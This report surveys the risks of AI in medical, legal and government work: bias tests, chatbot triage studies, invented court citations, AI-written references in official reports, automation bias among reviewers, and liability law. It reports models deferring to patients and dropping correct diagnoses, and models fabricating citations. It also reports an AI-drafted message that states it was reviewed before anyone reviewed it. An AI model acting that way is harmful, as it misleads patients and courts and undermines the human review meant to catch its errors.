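Test cases can exaggerate bias too. A prompt that labels a patient with a sprained ankle as homeless or bisexual draws attention to something a real note might not mention. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that used patients' actual outcomes to judge which changes were harmful. It found harm when the case mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use, but none from race, language or insurance. Tests with invented cases are good evidence that a model can treat groups differently, but much weaker evidence of how many patients it harms, which also depends on what the doctor does with the advice.

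### When a difference is medically correct

A model's medical advice should sometimes differ between demographic groups, and not only where pregnancy is possible. For example, American prescribing information for the epilepsy drug carbamazepine advises a genetic test for patients whose ancestry makes a certain gene variant more likely, because the variant raises the risk of a severe skin reaction.

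Mental health screening is harder to judge because depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people, and a doctor could defend offering them screening somewhat more often. Recommending it for all of them, regardless of why they came to hospital, is much harder to defend. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences that Omar and colleagues found.

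Testers often remove cases in which reversing the person's sex would change the situation. Rickman, for example, excluded records that mentioned mastectomies or domestic violence. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't show how models handle the cases where sex matters most.

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose listing, before the test, which differences between demographic groups would be defensible, so that nobody can excuse an awkward result afterwards. They also want independent clinicians to define a range of acceptable actions for each case, which would separate bias from ordinary disagreement about treatment. When they wrote the paper, only one clinician had reviewed four draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty, and the team did not consider the review complete.

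### Whether models are more biased than clinicians

Models may show less bias than clinicians in some areas. In one emergency department study cited by Young and Matthews, men and women reported similar pain, but 67% of the men and 60% of the women received a painkiller, and 56% of the men and 45% of the women received an opioid. The models in the pain audit mostly showed smaller gaps. This comparison is only approximate, because the clinicians treated real patients whose conditions may have differed, while the models answered questions about identical cases. A fair comparison would give clinicians and models the same cases, which Young and Matthews did not do.

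Language models and doctors both seem to be influenced by stigmatising language. Earlier experiments cited by Huang and colleagues found that doctors also chose less aggressive treatment after reading stigmatising notes. A model could still do more harm than a biased doctor, because many hospitals may use the same model.

A model is easier to test for bias than a doctor. A doctor would notice being shown the same patient first as a man and then as a woman, but a tester can give a model thousands of such pairs in an afternoon. Young and Matthews spent about $15 on commercial model services for their whole audit. Testing an AI scribe for accent bias would cost more because it requires recordings. Public bodies are legally required not to discriminate, but they do not always ask for such tests. Ontario did not require them when it selected AI scribe suppliers.

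## False information in medical, legal and policy advice

Advice from a language model often has no source text to check it against, whereas a reviewer can compare an AI scribe's note with the recording. When someone asks a chatbot whether to call an ambulance for a headache, or which court decisions support an argument, the model may answer entirely from patterns it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation gives the reader passages to compare with the answer, but general chatbots do not always use it.

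A lawyer with a case database can check in a minute whether a court decision exists, but a patient who is wrongly told that a symptom can wait two days would need medical knowledge to notice the error, and people usually ask because they lack that knowledge. Other users' opinions are little help. Among the 1,000 most used medical chatbots in OpenAI's store, Ogundoyin and colleagues found almost no correlation between factual accuracy and the number of conversations or reviews. They based their accuracy score on a single question, so they could have missed a weak correlation, but about 91% of the 6,233 medical chatbots they found had no ratings at all.

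### Medical advice to the public

The best evidence on how people use this advice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

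Participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They then chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
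| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot were more likely to name a relevant condition. Their odds were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that they succeeded in a little under half of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and about 43% of all their choices were right. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, so they were much better at naming a possible illness than at judging its urgency.

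Participants often left out information that the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms. In seven of those, the participant added details later. Participants also failed to use good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

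The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number. But much of the loss came from what people left out or ignored, which a tester would miss by only checking whether each sentence was true.

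Common ways of testing a chatbot before release would also have missed this problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

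The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models know more medicine and may ask better follow-up questions, but Bean and colleagues doubt that higher test scores will automatically help real users. The participants also had imaginary symptoms and received £2.25 each. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

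Researchers at Mount Sinai tested a newer product, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, for 960 answers. In 52% of its answers about emergencies, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough. For example, it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. It reliably recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

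This test involved no members of the public, and it gave the model all the information in one message with a fixed set of answers to choose from. Australian researchers repeated part of it with five other models and found that the format caused many of the errors. When the models could reply in their own words, they gave the right advice on an asthma case 80% of the time, up from 48%. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misleads real users, but the test does show that the product could miss an emergency when it had all the relevant facts.

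Documented injuries are rare, but doctors in Seattle reported one in 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning.

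### Medical advice to clinicians

A clinician is better able to judge a model's answer. In 2025, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI to test a tool built on GPT-4o that reviewed the record during a consultation and warned the clinician of possible mistakes. The trial covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

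Because the study involved real patients, it is stronger evidence than a test on written cases. However, patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they felt afterwards, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. The tool also interrupted clinicians when it detected a problem, so they did not have to think of a question to ask it. Other experiments have been less encouraging. In one cited by Bean and colleagues, physicians who used a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than those who did not, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

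Leaving out important information seems to be more dangerous than making something up. In late 2025, a team led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. The worst models gave advice that could have caused severe harm in about 22% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, accounted for roughly three quarters of the harmful errors. The best models gave safer advice than generalist physicians did.

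Models can also defer too easily to the patient. Shen and colleagues gave models cases in which the patient's account contradicted the test results. When the contradiction was added, GPT-5 reversed about 27% of its previously correct assessments, and DeepSeek about 6%. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. The test used only 40 cases, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. M3 Global Research, a market research company, describes a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible.

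Microsoft designed its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, partly to avoid this mistake. It has one model play five roles, including a doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the company's study of the system, published in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

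*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the test works. Each case started with a summary of two or three sentences. The physician or AI system could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, held the full case file and revealed a finding only when specifically asked for it. For tests the original patient never had, the gatekeeper made up plausible results, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant.

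Another model marked the diagnoses, counting an answer as correct if it would have led to broadly the right treatment. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, and the physicians flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, none of which revealed the diagnosis. The physicians also checked the marking of 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those the model had been too strict.

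The test therefore seems to measure diagnostic skill fairly well, but the comparison with physicians is less fair. The physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. The 2025 version reported that the system was four times as accurate as physicians without access to references, but it is only a little over twice as accurate as those with access. Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases partly to check for this, but those may be in the training data of models released in 2026.

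The gatekeeper in Microsoft's test also answered every clear question accurately and in clinical language, so the system never had to deal with a confused or forgetful patient. In the Oxford study, chatbots did much better with simulated patients than with real people, so Microsoft's figures may overstate how well MAI-DxO would work in a clinic. However, the Oxford participants had to work out for themselves what to tell the chatbot, whereas MAI-DxO asks for the information it needs. A product that interviews patients properly might avoid some of the drop in performance that Bean and colleagues found with real people.

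Neither study measured whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions in a standard form, usually the names of the parties, a year, a court and a number. A language model can easily imitate this form, so unless it looks the case up, it may produce a convincing citation to a decision that does not exist. If a lawyer copies the false citation into a filing without checking it, it reaches the court.

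The leading English ruling is *Ayinde*, a June 2025 High Court judgment covering two cases. In one, a homeless man was challenging the London borough of Haringey over its failure to house him, and his barrister cited five cases that did not exist. When Haringey's lawyers could not find them and asked for copies, the law centre acting for the man dismissed the problem as cosmetic. The barrister denied using AI to find the cases, but the court concluded that she had either deliberately invented the citations or used generative AI and untruthfully denied it.

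The other case was a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also listed the possible penalties, which include a public reprimand, a costs order, referral to a professional regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the most serious cases, referral to the police. The court found that the barrister's conduct in the Haringey case met the threshold for contempt, but decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. It referred her and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators. An earlier judge had already ordered the barrister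 and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards Haringey's costs.

American courts have imposed a wide range of penalties:

| Case | What the lawyers filed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Six invented decisions | $5,000 fine |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, May 2025 | About nine incorrect citations out of 27, at least two of them to cases that did not exist | About $31,000 in costs |
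| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | Invented citations in two filings | Public reprimand and removal of three lawyers from the case |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, September 2025 | 21 invented quotations out of 23 in one brief | $10,000 fine |

The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* chose a harsher penalty because she thought fines and embarrassment had failed to deter other lawyers. The number of cases supports her view. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on invented material. In early November 2025 it held about 500 cases from around the world, and he was adding two or three a day. At that rate the total would now be about 1,500.

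The database covers only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so the true number is higher. More than half of the entries from 2025 involved people representing themselves, who often cannot afford a lawyer or a subscription to a case database. Courts tend to fine them less, but an invented citation can still damage a good claim.

Judges do not always notice invented citations in time. In *Lacey*, the retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the invented authorities had nearly persuaded him, and that he discovered the problem only because he looked them up to learn more. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two invented decisions and refused the wife's request to reopen the case. She appealed, and in June 2025 the appeal court set the order aside and fined her former husband's lawyer $2,500.

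Opposing lawyers can miss invented citations too. In *Noland*, the court refused to award the other side its legal costs, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported the false quotations and seemed to have learned of them from the court.

### Invented references in government documents

Government reports usually have no opposing lawyer to check their footnotes. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five occasions when AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments.

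In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte charged the employment department about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited colleagues with works they had never written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about an earlier welfare scandal.

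Deloitte issued a corrected version in October that disclosed its use of GPT-4o. It also refunded the last instalment of its fee, a little under A$100,000. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This is reassuring only if the recommendations rested on other evidence. If removing a source does not change a report's conclusions, the authors may not have relied on it.

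In April 2026, the news site News24 reported that at least six of the 67 academic references in South Africa's draft national AI policy did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft that month and said the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The draft was still open for public comment, so it had not yet affected anyone's rights, but the withdrawal delayed the country's plans for regulating AI.

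In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that a US presidential commission's report on children's health cited at least seven studies that did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes confirmed that she had not written a paper credited to her. Some of the report's web links contained a tag associated with ChatGPT. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the report with a corrected version, but it did not withdraw the findings, which later informed federal health policy.

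### Official chatbots

False references in reports can mislead policymakers, and government chatbots can give citizens wrong advice about their rights. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found that the chatbot was advising users that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in New York.

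Eric Adams, then the mayor, kept the chatbot online while the city added warnings and tried to correct its answers. The warnings do little to help a tenant whose landlord has already followed the chatbot's advice, because the tenant never sees them. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut the chatbot down, calling it unusable and citing a cost of about half a million dollars. No journalist or official seems to have identified a tenant or worker who was harmed by its answers.

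The Alaska court system spent more than a year building a chatbot for people dealing with a dead relative's estate. Staff had expected it to take about three months, but the work ran over largely because they were not willing to release a chatbot that gave false answers. In one test, it suggested contacting the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, although the state has none. Staff eventually wrote 16 test questions covering common and difficult problems, because reviewing the answers to a longer set took too much time.

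Government staff can also give wrong answers. In October 2025, Canada's auditor general reported that the national tax agency's telephone staff accurately answered only about 17% of general questions about personal tax. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, which dates from 2020, answered two of six test questions correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five. Six questions are too few to rank the tools, and the auditors asked the staff different questions. But the results suggest that removing a flawed chatbot does not guarantee better advice.

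### Who finds the errors and who bears the harm

| | Who found the documented errors | Who bore the harm or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Researchers using test cases, and hospital doctors in the bromide case | Patients |
| Court filings | Judges and opposing lawyers | Clients, opponents and the lawyers themselves |
| Government reports | Academics and journalists | Taxpayers, and possibly people affected by the policy |
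| Official chatbots | Journalists and auditors | Tenants, workers and others whose rights the chatbot misstated |

The number of known errors in each field depends heavily on how easy they are to find. Court filings go to an opponent who has a reason to look for mistakes and can check whether each citation exists. Government reports are public, so academics may notice papers attributed to them that they never wrote. Charlotin's database therefore does not show that models give worse legal advice than medical advice.

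A lawyer who files an invented case can lose money or their career, and Deloitte lost part of its fee. In these examples, the person who used the AI tool was usually a professional who could have checked its output and had a duty to. But errors by New York's chatbot could harm people who had never used it, such as a tenant whose landlord asked it about housing vouchers.

Patients who ask a chatbot for advice are usually both the only person who reads the answer and the person it could harm. If a chatbot advises a patient to wait at home, and the patient waits two days when they needed an ambulance, their doctors may record a late arrival without learning about the advice.

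## Human review and who is liable for errors

Staff in hospitals and public offices normally read a model's output before anyone acts on it, and nearly every regulator relies on them to catch mistakes. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advises clinicians to "always check the results of an AI process" before making a clinical decision. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes stresses practitioners' "ongoing responsibility" to review and revise the drafts, according to Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS*. Reviewers may also be blamed for errors they miss, although experiments suggest that even trained professionals miss many.

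### What a useful check requires

In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, a GP with 26 consultations a day would spend nearly two hours checking notes. Clinicians in the NHS evaluation of scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation overall, so they probably checked their notes much faster.

The reviewer also has to know what was said. A doctor who checks the draft immediately can rely on memory, but one who checks it later, or a colleague who was not in the room, needs the recording or transcript. Replaying a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes, so in practice a reviewer can replay only the doubtful passages. A transcript is quicker to search, but it contains any mistakes the speech software made.

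Finally, reviewers need the authority to reject a draft and enough time to write their own. Managers can unintentionally take that time away. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work, reports that one manager interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's research on social work wanted to test whether AI would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one. Staff with twice as many visits to write up would have a strong reason to accept a draft that looks roughly right.

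### How many errors remain

A simple formula gives the number of faulty documents that survive review:

faulty documents filed = documents × error rate × share missed by reviewers

*For the record* cites a study in which review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about 12% of the faulty notes remained faulty (7.8 ÷ 63.6). In tests by Fox and colleagues, 24.8% of scribes' notes contained an error, not counting invented identities and dates. Suppose a group of hospitals files 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year, and the drafts have that error rate. If reviewers missed 12% of the faulty notes, the hospitals would file about 3,000 faulty notes a year (100,000 × 0.248 × 0.12). If reviewers missed half, the total would be 12,400.

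The lower figure is probably optimistic, because professional transcriptionists corrected the dictated notes in the older study before the doctors signed them. The study is good evidence that review can work when someone has the job of doing it, but most users of AI scribes have no transcriptionist. The errors Fox and colleagues found varied in severity, so not all of the 3,000 notes would be dangerous.

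The formula can mislead a hospital that treats the model's error rate and the share of errors doctors miss as independent. People tend to search less carefully when they rarely find anything. If a better model halved the error rate but doctors then missed twice the share of errors, the hospitals would still file 3,000 faulty notes.

### Experiments on automation bias

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

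| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust, so these figures do not describe ordinary practice.

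Clinicians have also accepted mistakes made by real software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

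NEJM Clinician reports on a randomised trial in 2025 of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received correct suggestions, and the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

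That result combines two effects. The group with flawed suggestions may have deferred to bad advice, but it also missed the good advice that the other group received. Separating these effects requires a comparison with people who work without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions. Incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice, which is clear evidence of automation bias.

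*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2025 trial, tested a way to reduce the problem. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

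This result is encouraging, but it does not replicate the earlier trial, because both groups received the same flawed recommendations. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the coloured light. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, in which case the light would turn green for a wrong answer and give the physician another reason to accept it.

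Seniority seems to help with language models as it did with mammograms. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, senior trainees were much less likely than junior ones to follow a model's misleading estimate of breast cancer risk. The sample was small and the trainees read written descriptions rather than images, but the finding still matters for staffing because hospitals often leave routine paperwork to junior doctors.

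### Patient messages and California's disclosure rule

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages in online portals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts also tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies. In a New York University study described in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, clinicians saved about 20 seconds per reply, though editing could offset some of that. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that drafts could add work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

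A service that only counts edits cannot tell whether its staff are correcting facts or style. Frequent editing is partly reassuring because it means doctors are reading the drafts, but a doctor can rewrite the greeting, add a personal detail and still leave a wrong dose in the next line.

Under California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must normally include a notice that AI generated the message, with instructions for reaching a human. They can leave out the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

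The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, and it spares patients a warning on text that a doctor has effectively adopted. But the law does not specify how thorough the review must be. A doctor can remove the notice by approving a draft after five seconds, and the patient then loses the only sign that the message should be checked.

Clinics can automate the claim that a person has reviewed a message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces an AI draft that ends by stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. That sentence was in the draft before the reviewer had changed anything.

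### Making review more reliable

Recorded sign-off, which Ontario recommends for AI scribes, shows who approved a document and when. This helps an investigator, but it is poor evidence that the person read the document. In the London case of a false diabetes diagnosis, a member of staff had noticed the mistake and still saved the wrong version. NHS Resolution wants fuller records, including how clinicians considered an AI output and why they followed or overrode it. Such records make sense for a diagnosis that a doctor reached with a chatbot, but justifying every line of an AI scribe's note would use up the time the scribe saved.

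Linking each sentence to the matching passage in the transcript should make checking faster, but the evidence for such links is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, so easier verification ought to reduce automation bias. The same review warns that explanations of an AI system's reasoning do not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong answers. Unlike an explanation, a link leads to the patient's own words, but a reader may take its mere presence as proof. A link also can't reveal an omission, and in the case of the rejected thumb splint it would have led to a passage that did mention a splint.

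Keeping the audio lets a clinician settle a disputed line in a note and lets a patient prove that the note is wrong. Its main use is probably in random audits that compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings. The supplier Accurx has a random sample of its scribe's notes reviewed every month, according to its vice-president, Satya Raghuvanshi, in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. A deployer would want its own audit too, because a supplier has an interest in finding few errors.

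Audits have to be fairly large. If 1% of signed notes contain a major error, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none (0.99⁵⁰). A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. An audit that compares the drafts with the signed versions can also measure the share of errors that reviewers miss. Few services seem to know this share.

Tim Cooper, a GP who works for the scribe supplier Heidi, argues in *Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored article in Healthcare Today, that the safety of AI scribes depends on clinicians reading carefully and that "almost nobody has been trained to do it". The American Nurses Association wants AI literacy to be a core competence for all registered nurses, Pennic (2026) reports in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*. Training may well help, but the physicians in the 2025 trial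 had taken a 20-hour course, and flawed suggestions still lowered their scores. Practice on drafts with planted errors would probably be more useful than general lessons about hallucination, and it would show each person what they tend to miss.

### Review that loosens in stages

Utah is testing a different approach, in which doctors check everything at first and less as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

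An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, covers renewals of 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Sources differ on how physicians check the renewals. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, they check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. The second arrangement would be much safer, because an AI that handles blood pressure tablets well might still make mistakes with antidepressants.

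Staged review uses doctors' attention well. A doctor who reads one prescription in ten can spend much longer on each and is less likely to approve them out of habit. But patients outside the sample bear more risk, because no doctor sees their prescriptions.

The early stages can detect common errors but can miss rare ones. Suppose that Nolla's AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰), in which case the full-approval stage would end without revealing the problem. With 250 patients, the chance falls to 8%. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but using the same patient numbers for a drug like warfarin would be much riskier, because a wrong dose can kill.

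If a supplier replaces the base model after the 500th patient, no doctor will have fully checked the new version, so a sensible scheme would return to the first stage after any major update.

### The professional and the employer

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. The taskforce concludes that AI has no legal personality and cannot be liable itself, and that existing law can deal with most claims. The statement is not binding, but *FutureProof* (2026), an article by the law firm Mills & Reeve, predicts that it will influence judges.

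A doctor is negligent if no responsible body of medical opinion would support their actions (the *Bolam* test), or if the opinion supporting them does not stand up to logical analysis (the *Bolitho* test). Using AI does not lower the standard. According to Mills & Reeve, a professional could be negligent for failing to investigate a tool, understand its limits or oversee its output. They could also be negligent for not using AI at all. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours.

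The patient usually sues the clinician's employer. NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating NHS organisation "far more likely" than claims against the developer. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence, and an NHS trust also has a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible for a patient's treatment even if it has contracted out part of it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI tool was defective.

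NHS Resolution's indemnity schemes pay for clinical negligence claims arising from NHS care, even when staff used AI in ways their employer had not approved. They do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. So an NHS doctor who misses an AI scribe's error is unlikely to pay the damages personally, but may still face a professional regulator and the strain of a claim. Clinicians in private practice have to arrange their own cover, and Clyde & Co warn that some policies do not make clear whether they cover losses involving AI.

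If the false aspirin allergy in Fox and colleagues' tests had reached a real patient's record, a hospital might later have withheld aspirin during a heart attack. To win a negligence claim against the doctor who signed the note, the patient would have to prove that a reasonably careful doctor would have deleted the entry before signing, and that aspirin would probably have reduced the damage. If the court decided that the doctor had checked the note properly and the error was too hard to spot, the claim would fail, and the patient would need to show that somebody else, perhaps the supplier, was at fault.

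Proving what the software did may be difficult. The taskforce suggests experts could rerun the prompts and compare the results, but the same prompt can produce different answers, and the supplier may have changed the model since. NHS Resolution therefore advises organisations to record which version of each tool they used and when.

### The supplier

A deployer that has paid damages can try to recover the money from the supplier, either through an indemnity in the contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one liable party claim a share from another. But AI suppliers' contracts sometimes limit or exclude the supplier's responsibility for how its system performs, according to the Medical Protection Society, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026). NHS Resolution advises organisations to require suppliers to hold adequate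 indemnity cover and to agree in advance how to recover the cost of a claim. A large hospital group might get such terms, but a GP practice with a standard subscription probably has little power to negotiate.

The company behind the base model is harder to hold liable. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce finds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm caused by products built on them. Hallucination in a medical note is foreseeable in 2026, so courts may have to decide how much a developer must have foreseen.

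Patients can also bring claims under product liability law, which requires them to prove that a defective product harmed them but not that the manufacturer was careless. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for physical goods, and Clyde & Co think it might cover a scanner with built-in AI but probably not a chatbot. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, with a public consultation expected in the second half of 2026.

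The European Union has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026 and which should also apply in Northern Ireland. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) summarises the main changes. The directive treats software, including standalone AI, as a product. Manufacturers can be liable for unsafe updates after the sale, and they cannot exclude liability by contract. If the technology makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, provided this is at least probable.

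Under the directive, a supplier could still argue that an AI scribe that makes occasional errors is not defective, because its instructions tell clinicians to check every note. A court would then have to decide whether suppliers can reasonably expect clinicians to catch those errors, and the experiments on automation bias would become evidence. The directive mainly covers injury, psychological harm and property damage. A mother whose care file contains a false remark about drinking, or a patient who receives worse advice because of her race, would usually need to rely on other laws.

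### Whether the reviewer should carry the risk

The Medical Protection Society argues that clinicians are becoming a "liability sink", meaning that they bear legal responsibility for faults they cannot control. In one of its hypothetical cases, an AI system wrongly recommends more warfarin for a woman who has recently been ill. Her GP follows the advice, and she has a serious bleed. In another, an AI system and then a radiologist miss a sign of lung cancer on an X-ray. The society wants suppliers to share liability in both cases.

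Its argument is stronger because a GP could face a claim either for overriding a correct recommendation or for following a wrong one. The supplier knows far more about how often the software fails and is the only party that can fix it. The society does have a financial interest, since it funds doctors' defence against claims and would benefit if suppliers paid more of them.

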